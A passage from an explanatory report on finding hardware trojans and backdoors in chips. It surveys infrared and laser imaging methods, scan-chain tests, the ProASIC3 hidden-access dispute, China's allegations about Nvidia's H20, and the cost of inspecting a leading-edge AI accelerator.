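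Solid immersion lenses also have a small field of view, which makes it hard to cover a whole chip. Adato and colleagues calculated that imaging one square centimetre in steps of 10 to 100 nanometres takes between 10 billion and a trillion measurements. At a million measurements per second, this would take about three hours to 12 days.

### Huang's microscope

In 2023 Huang focused and composed every picture by hand and picked each sharp one from dozens of blurred ones. A year later, in his bunniestudios blog post *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, he presented a machine that scans a whole chip in minutes, at a few seconds per square millimetre. It consists of an infrared camera on a microscope, two 1,050-nanometre lamps with adjustable angles, and an open-source motion platform bought as a kit.

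Focusing is difficult because the 10× lens has a depth of field of only about 8.5 micrometres, according to bunniestudios' *A Kinematically Coupled, Nanometer-Resolution Piezo Focus Stage* (2024). Three motors level the chip, and a separate stage moves it up and down in nanometre steps. Each picture covers a strip 0.8 millimetres wide, and a chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres takes a few hundred overlapping pictures. Huang wrote his own stitching software because programs made for panoramic photos fail on a chip's repeating patterns.

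Huang thinks most owners could use a modified USB microscope instead of building this machine. They would compare their pictures with reference images from the few people who have an automated microscope. He wants inspection equipment to cost hundreds to perhaps thousands of dollars.

Huang's argument depends on the low price of inspection. An attacker might spend tens of millions of dollars on the ability to plant trojans, and hardly anyone now looks inside the chips they buy. If even a modest number of users inspected theirs, the attacker would risk losing that investment and might choose a different target. Widespread inspection works even against an attacker who alters only some of the chips, because many owners together can examine far more chips than a laboratory could tear down. But it deters only attackers whose trojans are large enough to show up in the images.

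### What the images show

Infrared images easily show a chip's large parts, such as processor cores, memory blocks and the pads that connect the chip to its package. Huang considers this enough to expose most counterfeits.

Huang thinks the method has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130 nm chip. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels, and he estimates that the images can rule out extra logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each, typically with about 20 transistors. The 22 nm image would have been sharper if the manufacturer had polished the back of the chip instead of only grinding it.

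That limit leaves enough room for a trojan, because a couple of dozen flip-flops contain nearly 500 transistors and the trigger that checks a 64-bit bus for one secret number needs fewer than 350. Huang gave his estimate next to an image of a single small processor core, so the total that could hide on a whole chip may be much larger. He based the estimate on his judgement of the pictures rather than on a blind test like the one in Bochum. His software for counting gates automatically was still unfinished.

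The images show little of the upper wiring, so an inspector would miss a rerouted wire there. Huang also doesn't offer the method as a defence against altered doping, for which he relies on precautions in the circuit design.

Memory is easier to check. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026), Huang explains why an attacker might want to hide extra memory in a chip. A few kilobytes would not enlarge a small chip, and normal process variation would mask their power use. If the memory responded only after a program wrote the right sequence of secret words to it, software would be very unlikely to find it.

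An infrared image would show such a memory block, because even the smallest one is far larger than the finest visible detail. Huang's example block holds 1,024 words of 32 bits each. Its storage cells are too small to see, but the image shows 32 column circuits, one per bit, with 16 on each side of a central strip. An attacker who widened the block would have to add column circuits, which an inspector could count.

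Extra rows are harder to rule out. Each row in this block holds four words, so one more row would add 128 bits, enough to store an encryption key. An attacker who changes only the design code would also need larger address circuits, because ten address bits can distinguish only 1,024 words. But an attacker at the factory could draw a custom row, and Huang calls detecting it "a coin toss". He thinks an inspector would probably notice it at 22 nm, but he can't rule out a very compact row that escapes notice. An inspector could settle a suspicion with an electron microscope, but this would destroy the chip. Huang estimates that inspection reduces the memory an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes.

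The images in this example came from a much more expensive laser microscope at Fail Sec Labs. Huang writes that a home-built instrument shows many of the same details, with less contrast.

### Adding an electrical self-test

Huang proposes using a scan chain to check what the camera can't resolve. Almost every chip has one for finding manufacturing faults. In test mode, it links the chip's registers, which store intermediate results, into one long chain. A tester shifts a pattern of bits into the chain, lets the logic between the registers process it, and shifts the result out. With enough patterns, the tester can work out how that logic behaves, including how its gates are wired together.

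A scan chain test isn't enough on its own, because an attacker could alter the circuit to recognise the test. The altered circuit would use a copy of the original logic to give correct outputs during testing, and the malicious logic the rest of the time. This takes extra gates, and infrared imaging limits how many could be added without being detected. If the smallest circuit that could defeat the test needs more gates than that limit, the two checks together rule out this kind of trojan.

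At 130 nm, a simple scan chain may be enough. For 22 nm chips, Huang suggests splitting the chain into several segments and testing them with patterns that can't be predicted from one another, so that a cheating circuit would need dozens of gates. For the most advanced chips, that number would have to be raised to hundreds, which would take more segments and other design changes. Running the test at high speed also helps, because signals from gates hidden far away would arrive too late.

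But a trojan doesn't always have to detect the scan test to pass it. The 64-bit trigger stays dormant unless a test pattern happens to contain its secret number. At 22 nm, this trigger could stay within Huang's estimated limit and pass the test without an untampered copy of the circuit. Huang acknowledges that his combined method gives only a probability, and he hopes to find a mathematical proof of how much logic could escape it.

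Chip companies would also have to cooperate. They usually keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before delivery, because it can read out everything stored in the chip. Huang suggests letting buyers run the test and then permanently disable the chain. In reply to a reader, he added that designers should connect a chip's spare cells to the scan chain. Otherwise an attacker could wire these cells into a trojan without adding anything visible from the back.

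### Baochip, a chip made to be inspected

Huang has since brought out a security chip, the Baochip-1x, whose package is designed to allow infrared inspection, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes the chip as about four millimetres on a side and made by TSMC in a 22 nm process. Anyone can read the design code of its five open-source processor cores and compare the number and type of memory blocks in that code with those visible in an image of their own chip.

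Huang could afford to make the Baochip because Crossbar was already designing a 22 nm security chip and let him put his processors in unused space. The die therefore also carries Crossbar's proprietary Arm processor, which the Baochip leaves switched off. The internal bus, the USB connection and the analog parts are also closed-source. Huang argues that the closed parts carry data but don't process it, but concedes that nobody can definitively rule out a backdoor in them.

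In March 2026, CNX Software reported that a circuit board with the chip started at $9.50 (*Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU*, 2026). By then Huang had handed out hundreds of samples and expected a few thousand production chips, with more late in the year. The campaign to sell the boards raised $37,038. In May, Huang told buyers that he was struggling with the effects of the AI boom and trade disputes (Andrew 'bunnie' H, *Late-May Backer News*, 2026).

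### Identifying gates by their reflection

Adato and colleagues at Boston University proposed a way to identify gates that are too small to see clearly. The short wires inside a gate act as antennas. A wire of length L responds most strongly to a wavelength of about 2nL, where n is roughly 3 near the silicon, so a 200-nanometre wire responds at about 1,200 nanometres. Each type of gate has its own arrangement of wires, so the wavelengths it reflects most strongly can help identify it.

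The inspector measures each gate's brightness at a few wavelengths and polarisations, which are the directions in which the light wave vibrates. Software then works out the most probable gate type c from the measurements M₁ to M₅:

P(c | M₁ … M₅) ∝ P(c) · P(M₁ | c) · … · P(M₅ | c)

P(c) is how common the gate type is, and the other terms on the right are the probabilities that a gate of that type produces each measurement. Each gate would need only one measurement at each wavelength, so measuring a square centimetre would take minutes.

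The researchers tested this in simulation on six gate types from an open 45 nm library. With five measurements per gate, the software identified more than 85% correctly, compared with about 16% for random guessing. On a chip with 1.47 million cells, such as Bochum's 28 nm chip, an error rate of 15% would produce about 220,000 false alarms. Adato and colleagues expect a trojan to stand out anyway, because its gates would be clustered among scattered errors. Looking for clusters doesn't help with a single swapped cell. The software often confused XOR with XNOR gates, which are among the pairs that looked identical in the Bochum images. Real chips also have many more cell types, as well as upper metal layers that the simulation left out.

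The same group had already proposed making the chip easier to inspect. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans using backside optical imaging of embedded watermarks* (2015), Zhou, Adato and colleagues redesigned the filler cells in a library to reflect infrared light strongly. From the back, the fillers form a pattern of bright marks, and an attacker who removes some to make room for a trojan leaves a gap in the pattern. The inspector only has to tell bright areas from dark ones, so the images can be fairly coarse.

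This approach, like a tightly packed layout, doesn't protect against a swap of two logic cells. Trippel and colleagues note that designers can't fill all the empty space on a chip with tamper-evident cells, because the wiring becomes too crowded. Reflective cells don't have to be wired to each other, so they may cause less crowding, but their metal still takes up room in the lowest layer.

### Laser images of a chip's logic states

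Unlike a photograph, laser logic state imaging shows which transistors are switched on as well as how the chip is built. Krachenfels and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, used it to look for trojans in the configuration of FPGAs.

The researchers stopped the chip's clock, so that every transistor stayed on or off, and made the supply voltage rise and fall about 80,000 times per second. This changes the number of free electrons in a transistor, and therefore how much infrared light it reflects. Transistors that are on respond differently from those that are off. The researchers moved an infrared beam across the back of the chip and recorded only the part of the reflection that flickered at the same rate as the voltage. They then subtracted this image from an image of the clean circuit. A trojan shows up even if nothing has triggered it,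 because the changing voltage affects its transistors too.

The team tested two 28 nm FPGAs and one 20 nm FPGA. On all three, it could see a change to a single lookup table, the small block an FPGA uses to perform one logic function. On one of the 28 nm chips, it also detected a rerouted signal and two trojans from a public collection, one with six added gates and one with a counter. Two images of the same clean circuit showed no clear differences.

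The beam was about 1 micrometre wide, much larger than a transistor. It moved in steps of a few nanometres, so neighbouring pixels contained different mixtures of the same transistors, and changing the circuit changed those mixtures. A solid immersion lens could improve the resolution to 250 nanometres. Intel has used the technique on single inverters in a 14 nm test chip, but to study known test structures rather than to search for trojans.

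The scan is slow, taking 55 minutes for a million-pixel image at 3.3 milliseconds per pixel. The researchers also had to remove capacitors from the circuit board, because these smooth out the voltage changes that the method relies on. The chip survives, but the inspector has to repair the board afterwards.

The method also needs a clean reference image, taken with the clock stopped at exactly the same point. Krachenfels and colleagues did not measure how much clean chips differ from one another, or report a detection probability or false-alarm rate. For custom chips, they suggest using the layout file as the reference instead. They argue that the laser should also reveal altered doping and the capacitor in an A2 trojan, since both affect the reflected light, but they had no such chips to test. In *Trojan-D2*, Parvin, Goli and colleagues (2023) pursued the idea for custom chips. They added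 trojans to the layout of a processor core in a commercial 28 nm process and proposed an analytical method to detect them.

### Power wiring and protective layers on the back

All these methods need a clear view through the back of the chip, and chip manufacturers are starting to put power wiring there. This frees space on the front for signals, but the metal blocks infrared light. Leading accelerators in 2024, such as Nvidia's H100, still had their power wiring on the front. Huang acknowledged that his method cannot inspect a chip with power wiring on the back. He could think of no reliable check for the most advanced chips except X-ray ptychography. He therefore assumes that a secure system would keep its most important keys on a separate chip that can be inspected.

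Manufacturers also have a security reason to block the view, because an attacker can use the same access to steal data. AMD's security bulletin *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* concerns an optical attack on the company's 7-Series FPGAs, which include one of Krachenfels's test chips. The attack requires access to the back of the die and threatens the secrecy of the chip's configuration. AMD advises customers at high risk to consider protective enclosures and coatings that make this access harder. Krachenfels and colleagues, by contrast, advise buyers who want to check for trojans to choose a package that leaves the back of the die exposed.

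In November 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The article pictures a Versal Gen 2, a chip with programmable logic, and is not evidence that AMD's AI accelerators have the same protection. If this protection spreads to accelerators, a supplier could block infrared inspection and give a legitimate security reason.

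## Chips designed by the party under suspicion: the ProASIC3 and Nvidia H20 cases

When the supplier designed the chip, a perfect match with the supplier's layout file doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the file may contain it too. Researchers demonstrated undocumented access to one such chip, the programmable ProASIC3, but people still disagreed about whether to call it a backdoor. The Chinese government raised suspicions of a backdoor in another, Nvidia's H20 accelerator, without publishing any evidence from the chip.

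### Undocumented access to the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA that the US company Actel designed in 2002 and launched in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Its uses include military equipment and the Boeing 787. The chip keeps its configuration in its own flash memory, whereas many FPGAs load theirs from a separate memory chip that a competitor could copy. Actel told customers that nobody could read the configuration back because the chip had no circuitry for doing so.

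Skorobogatov and Woods tested this claim in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012). They examined a version of the chip made in a 130 nm process, with seven metal layers and about 1.9 million bits of configuration data. They sent commands to the chip's test port and measured its power use, but took no images of the circuit.

The port follows the JTAG standard, which most chip manufacturers use for testing. A tester first shifts a command into the chip's instruction register, then shifts data into the data register that command selects. Actel had not published the ProASIC3's commands, but its design software produced programming files that contained some of them. The researchers learned these, then tried the rest. For each command, they measured the length of the data register it selected. A length other than one bit meant the command had a function.

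This kind of search is quick if the instruction register is short. Registers usually have 4 to 32 bits. Eight bits allow only 256 commands, while 32 bits allow 4.3 billion. Some functions also need several commands in a particular order, and the number of possible sequences has no limit.

The search turned up many hidden registers, some of which could not be written to. One function required a 128-bit key, and its designers had protected it unusually well against power measurements, with an unstable internal clock, low-power transistors and a layout that balanced out most of the signal. With an ordinary oscilloscope, the researchers would have had to guess 32 bits correctly at once to see any difference in the chip's power use. Trying all 2^32 values at 15 seconds each would have taken about 2,000 years.

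The researchers instead used their own hardware for a technique they call pipeline emission analysis. It delays the power signal from one test and subtracts it from the next, leaving mainly the difference between them. It also records a band of frequencies only 20 kilohertz wide, compared with 200 megahertz for the oscilloscope. Electronic noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth, so a band 10,000 times narrower contains a hundredth of the noise. According to the researchers' conference slides, extracting the key takes 32 hours and the components cost less than $100.

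The key unlocked the chip's factory test and debug mode, but the researchers still had to work out the control registers before they could read the configuration. The whole search took two weeks. They found the same access in three related product families, and Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) quotes them as saying a single key unlocked all these chips.

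Skorobogatov and Woods succeeded because the hidden function responded to commands through a port they already knew about. Their search would not have found a trigger activated by a secret number on an internal data bus. A teardown of the ProASIC3 might also have revealed the hidden function, but only to an inspector who reconstructed the test circuitry and asked why it contained an undocumented key check.

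### A backdoor or a debugging feature

An early draft of the paper leaked in May 2012 and led to reports that Chinese manufacturers had planted a backdoor in an American military chip. Robert Graham of Errata Security rejected this interpretation in *Bogus story* (2012). He pointed out that designers assemble chips from ready-made blocks, that a JTAG debugger is one of the most common blocks, and that changing a chip to remove one is expensive. Locking the more dangerous commands with a key known only to the manufacturer could be a security feature or a secret backdoor, depending on who is describing it.

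Graham thought it highly improbable that the factory had added such a complex function. He thought a factory could much more easily re-enable a function that the designer had included and then switched off. In that case, the factory would make only a small change, because the large unwanted function would already be in the design. Comparing the chip with its layout file could reveal the change, but not that the rest of the function was unwanted.

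Microsemi, which had acquired Actel, described the function as an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said the facility was disabled in all shipped chips and that, once a customer had programmed a chip, only someone with that customer's passcode could enter it. The company told eeNews Europe there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security".

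The researchers replied that customers had to set a special fuse before their own passcode protected the facility, and that the company had not told customers this. The researchers could also extract the passcode with the same power measurements. Skorobogatov later wrote on his website, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with them and confirmed that the facility was the factory test interface. He also denied ever having accused China of planting it.

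By then, both sides accepted that Actel had built the interface deliberately. The researchers had found traces of it in Actel's design software, which makes an accident or a secret addition by the factory very unlikely. But these traces don't show why Actel wanted the access. The key's strong protection doesn't show this either, since an engineer would protect a dangerous test mode in the same way as a backdoor.

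One of the hidden functions serves both purposes. It adjusts the voltage at which the chip distinguishes a stored 0 from a stored 1, which is useful for testing flash memory. Erasing the memory leaves faint differences in charge between cells that held 0s and cells that held 1s. The researchers moved the voltage threshold into that narrow range and recovered the configuration from an erased chip. The quick version of the method was 99% accurate, which would leave about 19,000 wrong bits in this chip, but a slower version recovered everything.

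Skorobogatov and Woods acknowledge in their slides that an outsider can't distinguish between a trojan, a backdoor planted by a contractor and a test feature. Their paper therefore counts an undocumented command as a backdoor if it gives access to the user's protected data when that is supposed to be impossible, regardless of why the command was added.

This test is more practical for a buyer than intent. The ProASIC3 failed it regardless of what Actel's engineers intended, because the company had sold the chip on the promise that nobody could read the configuration. Even Graham, who saw no malice in the circuit, accepted a reader's argument that this marketing was a serious wrong. The test works only if the supplier has made a specific promise and someone finds the function that breaks it.

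### China's allegations about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US limits on AI chip exports. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit relevant materials. According to Fortune (2025), the concern was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

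Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The statement mentions "serious security issues" but describes no circuit, test or incident. It cites calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. If the experts were right, Nvidia could build such functions, but that would not show that it had put them in the H20.

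Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that gave the authorities a way into encrypted communications and in which researchers soon found serious weaknesses. The post gives a reason Nvidia would not want to build a backdoor, but no evidence about the chip that an outsider could check.

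A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs noted that no formal cybersecurity review had started at that point. The regulator had opened such a review into the US memory manufacturer Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* later cited a Wall Street Journal report that China was requiring a security review of Nvidia's processors and urging AI companies to buy domestic ones in the meantime.

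Neither the regulator nor Nvidia appears to have published a physical inspection of the H20, and apparently no one has published a finding on whether the chip contains a backdoor. A laboratory in China could have torn one down without announcing it. The authorities might want to keep a backdoor secret so that they could study it, and they would gain little from publishing a clean result while encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

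Trade has since shifted to the H200, a more powerful chip. Newsday reported that in early 2026 the US government allowed its export to China on condition that the chips first undergo a third-party review. Because the US imposed that review, it wouldn't necessarily reassure a Chinese buyer about backdoors. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* reports that sales are approved case by case and that deliveries were held up despite the approval.

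### What a location check would put in the chip

The tracking proposal that worried the Chinese regulator is the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of AI chips to China. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several ways to comply. Two would require no change to the chip. The exporter's customers could accept periodic audits, or a US-headquartered company could certify that it still controls the chips. Alternatively, the chips could prove their location by exchanging signals with a trusted server. The draft also lets the Commerce Department approve other methods.

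Location checks by signal rely on the speed of light. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time t for the round trip. The chip's distance d can't exceed

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Someone can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The signature matters because it prevents a different computer near the server from answering for a chip in another country.

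A location check alone doesn't let anyone turn the chip off. The chip would also need a way to stop working when it receives a command or fails to receive permission. The two functions can share parts, such as the secret key and the server connection, so an inspector who found those parts could not immediately tell which function they served.

The inspector might also find nothing on the die, because the draft allows software or firmware to perform the location check. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip's own controllers, and the supplier can change it after delivery. The circuits needed for the check might already be there for ordinary reasons, such as verifying that an update is genuine. An electron microscope would show those circuits but not how they will be used after the next update.

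In its August statement, Nvidia distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software that customers control. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's distinction is reasonable as long as the customer can switch the software off. If the chip accepts only firmware that the supplier has signed and the customer can't read, the customer has to rely on the supplier's assurance that the software can be switched off.

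The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill. On 18 November, Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) said that negotiations were continuing and that Congress was expected to release the final text in December. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips.

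The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

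Foster's account makes the Chinese regulator's claim about mature tracking technology more plausible, but it doesn't show that Nvidia had installed this technology in the H20. If the law passes and the Commerce Department chooses location signals, future exported chips will contain a publicly known tracking function. A foreign buyer would then have to work out whether that function does anything else, which is harder than showing that it exists.

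### Recovering the circuit without a reference

A buyer who wants to answer such questions from the chip alone has to reconstruct the circuit, starting by identifying its cells. In the Bochum experiment, the layout file supplied the position and name of every cell. Without that file, software has to find where each cell begins and ends, then group the cell images that look alike. An engineer can trace the transistors and internal wiring of one example from each group to determine its logic function, and the software applies the result to the rest of the group.

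In 2025 researchers tested cell extraction without a golden reference on one encryption circuit. They recovered 100% of the cells at 90 nm and 92.78% at 32 nm. At the 32 nm failure rate, about one cell in 14, the method would fail on about 106,000 of the 1.47 million cells in Bochum's 28 nm chip.

The errors matter more for groups of cells that work together. The 64-bit trigger described earlier needs about 21 gates. If the errors were independent, the chance of recovering all 21 correctly would be 0.9278^21, or 21%. In practice, errors probably concentrate in certain types of cell, so some circuits would be recovered perfectly and others would be wrong everywhere. An inspector might still recognise a trigger from the gates that were recovered correctly, but couldn't reliably read the secret number from it.

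The inspector then has to trace the wires through every metal layer to build the netlist. With a layout file, a tracing error shows up as a mismatch, and someone can recheck that spot. Without one, the error becomes part of the netlist. Some errors are noticeable because they produce an impossible circuit, such as two gates that drive the same wire in opposite directions, or a gate whose input connects to nothing. But if the software swaps two neighbouring wires, the result may be a valid circuit that does something else.

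Ordinary images of a chip's wiring also don't show the charge in its flash memory cells, so they can't reveal what the memory contains. After each ProASIC3 is made, the factory writes values specific to that chip into a hidden flash memory. The researchers also list the key to the test mode among the things that can be overwritten, so the key isn't fixed in the wiring. Even a perfect netlist of the chip would show where the key is checked but not the key itself.

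### Working out what the circuit does

A netlist recovered from images is a list of millions of unnamed gates. The designers' code might have labelled a group of 32 memory elements as a counter, but the chip contains only the elements and their connections. Software can recover some of this structure by examining small groups of gates. For a group with six inputs, it can calculate the output for all 64 input combinations and compare the results with a library of known functions, such as adding two bits. If it finds 32 such groups in a row, each passing a carry to the next, it has probably found a 32-bit adder.

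In their 2014 study, Subramanyan and colleagues used software methods of this kind to determine the function of between 45% and 93% of the gates in their test circuits. The largest circuit, the system-on-chip mentioned earlier, has more than 375,000 logic elements, and the software left about 120,000 of them for an analyst to work out.

A large AI accelerator with 100 billion transistors would have about 25 billion gates at four transistors per gate, 67,000 times as many as that system-on-chip. This ratio overstates the work, since much of the chip is memory and the same processing block appears many times. An analyst can study one copy and have software confirm that the others match. But even if repetition reduced the task by a factor of 100, it would still be about 670 times as large as for the system-on-chip.

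AI models could help identify the circuitry that pattern matching leaves unexplained. For example, a model could examine an unlabelled block, suggest that it is a memory controller, and write design code that describes it. An inspector could then test that code against the recovered gates, using software that chip designers already have for checking whether two circuit descriptions compute the same function. The check would catch a wrong description, but it can be very slow on some circuits, such as large multipliers, and it couldn't determine whether the block belongs in the chip.

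Searching the supplier's design code for backdoors would be easier for a model than interpreting bare gates, because code has names, comments and a clear division into blocks. However, the suspected designer wrote those names and comments. A key check labelled as a factory diagnostic might be one, or it might be a backdoor with a false label. A model that relies heavily on such labels could be easier to fool than one that sees only the gates.

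The final step is to judge which functions shouldn't be there. An inspector can look for circuits that compare data with a long fixed number, memory that no documented operation uses, or a path from an outside connection to the registers that control the chip's security. All of these also occur in chips without trojans, because manufacturers need ways to test memory, repair defects and investigate failures, and have commercial reasons not to document them.

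For the H20, the researchers' definition of a backdoor is more useful than a search for malice. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips have no kill switches. If an inspector found a way for an outsider to stop an H20 without the owner's permission, that statement would be false, whatever Nvidia's reason for building the function. If the inspector found only a key check of unknown purpose, the finding would probably lead to the same kind of dispute as the one over the ProASIC3.

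### If the supplier discloses its design

A supplier could make all this much easier by giving the buyer its layout file. Software can extract a netlist from the file without the errors that come from imaging. The inspector can then tear down a few chips and compare them with the file, as the Bochum team did. That comparison could expose a supplier that removed a backdoor from the file but left it in the chip, although it may miss altered doping and look-alike cells, as described earlier.

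The disclosed file still wouldn't show what the circuit does, so the supplier would also have to provide the design code. The inspector could check that the code matches the netlist, the netlist matches the layout, and the layout matches the chip. Reviewers could then read the code instead of reconstructing billions of gates. A backdoor could still go undetected if the reviewers mistook it for something legitimate, or if it depended on firmware that the supplier had not yet written.

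The disclosure would also have to include firmware. The buyer would need to read the current version, confirm that the chip runs it, and be able to refuse later versions. Otherwise, a complete review of the hardware would be valid only until the next update. But a buyer who refuses updates also misses the supplier's fixes for security flaws.

Suppliers have strong reasons not to share a chip's layout and code. For a leading accelerator, these are among the designer's most valuable secrets, and a buyer could pass them to a competitor. They would also help attackers find accidental weaknesses. If Nvidia gave them to a Chinese regulator, it would be sharing the kind of technology that US export controls are meant to protect. The regulator asked Nvidia for supporting materials in 2025, but the published statement doesn't mention design files.

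The buyer's inspectors could instead examine the files at the supplier's premises, on computers they can't copy from, or both sides could appoint a neutral laboratory. Either arrangement would protect the secrets better but make the review less convincing, because the inspectors would be using equipment the supplier controls or the buyer would have to trust the laboratory. The reviewers would also need to check that the layout compared with the torn-down chips was the one they had reviewed. The supplier could let them do this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would change if even one shape in the layout changed.

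### Comparing copies from different buyers

An inspector can image two copies of a chip and look for differences without the supplier's help and without understanding the circuit. A third copy can resolve most false alarms from dust and noise. The comparison could expose a supplier that sends altered chips to one customer and normal ones to everyone else.

If a supplier adds a backdoor to every chip it exports to China, a Chinese buyer could compare a thousand of them without finding it. Comparing them with chips sold in another country is more informative, provided both versions use the same die. Companies often make a slower version of a processor by disabling parts of the faster one, so an inspector could compare the transistors and wiring even if the two products perform differently. Any difference in the circuit would need an explanation. Differences in fuses and firmware would be harder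 to interpret, because the supplier uses fuses and firmware to create the slower version.

Skorobogatov and Woods pointed out that full reverse engineering can miss a change present in only a few chips, and suggested that their power measurements were fast enough to check every chip before use. They had not yet shown this, and the method would still have to distinguish a real change from process variation.

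Comparing copies of the ProASIC3 with each other would not have exposed the hidden access, because the researchers found it throughout the product family, with the same key.

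## What it would cost to inspect a leading-edge AI accelerator

All these comparisons start with images of the chip. The chips in the Bochum experiment each had one or two square millimetres of circuitry, while a current AI accelerator has about 1,600 square millimetres in its processor dies alone, with much smaller transistors. Puschner and colleagues nevertheless concluded in their slides that the search can scale to large chips if the images are good enough. Nobody appears to have published what that would cost, so the estimate below combines published scanning speeds and error rates with assumed prices for staff and equipment.

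### What is in the package

Rubin, the AI accelerator that Nvidia described in detail in July 2026, has 336 billion transistors on two linked processor dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a factory can print. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, add that the dies are made on a 3 nm process and that two smaller dies handle the connections to other chips.

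No teardown of Rubin seems to be public yet, but its predecessor Blackwell gives an idea of the rest. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian company that takes chips apart commercially, found eight memory stacks in Blackwell's package, each with a controller die underneath. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* also describes small silicon bridges that connect the dies. If Rubin follows the same plan, an inspector would have to deal with these parts:

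| Part | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 | Do the calculations |
| Connection dies | 2 | Link the processor to other GPUs and to a CPU |
| Memory dies | 96 (8 stacks of 12) | Store 288 gigabytes of data |
| Controller dies | 8 | Pass data between the memory and the processor |
| Silicon bridges | Unknown | Carry signals between neighbouring dies |
| Substrate and small components | 1 substrate | Connect the package to the circuit board |
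| Lid and stiffener | 1 set | Spread heat and keep the package flat |

That makes 108 dies, not counting the bridges. If each memory and controller die measures about 100 square millimetres, their combined area is more than six times that of the two processor dies. Most of this area is repetitive storage, but the controller dies handle everything the processor reads or writes, so an attacker could do a lot of damage there. The estimate below covers only the processor dies, so it is too low for the whole package.

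According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*, Morgan Stanley says Nvidia plans to charge large customers $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator in a complete rack. A rack holds 72 of them and costs about $7.8 million. A buyer who can't get single accelerators would have to take the samples out of a rack.

The images must be sharp enough to show the chip's finest structures. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* gives dimensions for N3E, one of TSMC's 3 nm processes. The closest metal lines repeat every 23 nanometres, so a wire is about 11 or 12 nanometres wide with a gap of the same size beside it. Transistor gates repeat every 48 nanometres. Rubin may use a different version of the process, but its dimensions should be similar.

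The number of metal layers in Rubin is not public. If it has 15, an inspector would have to photograph 31 levels on each die: the 15 metal layers, the 14 via layers between them, the contacts and the transistors.

### How long the imaging would take

The simplest way to estimate the imaging time is to scale up the Bochum experiment. The team took 36 hours to image 0.962 square millimetres of its 28 nm chip, or 37.4 hours per square millimetre. At that speed, one level of an 800-square-millimetre die would take almost 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years.

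Those images would be too coarse for Rubin. The average cell in the 28 nm chip covered 0.66 square micrometres. Rubin has about 210 transistors per square micrometre, so a four-transistor gate covers about 0.019 square micrometres, less than a thirtieth as much. The Bochum team already had trouble with contacts only a few pixels wide.

With pixels 1 nanometre wide, the finest wire would be 11 or 12 pixels across, and each level of the die would have 8 × 10^14 pixels. If the beam spends 2 microseconds on each pixel, imaging one level takes 1.6 billion seconds, or 51 years.

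Under the same assumptions, imaging one square millimetre takes 23 days and produces 10^12 pixels, or one terabyte of data at one byte per pixel. In 2021, failure analysts who started from the same assumptions calculated 29 days and 1.25 terabytes, both about a quarter higher. An overlap of about 10% in each direction between neighbouring images would explain most of the difference, since the microscope would scan the overlapping strips twice. The figures below leave out the overlap.

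One electron beam is too slow, but ZEISS, a German manufacturer, sells a microscope with 91 beams that scan neighbouring parts of the sample at once, each with its own detector. The company says the microscope images a square centimetre in about three hours with pixels 3.5 nanometres wide. At that rate, one level of an 800-square-millimetre die would take about a day.

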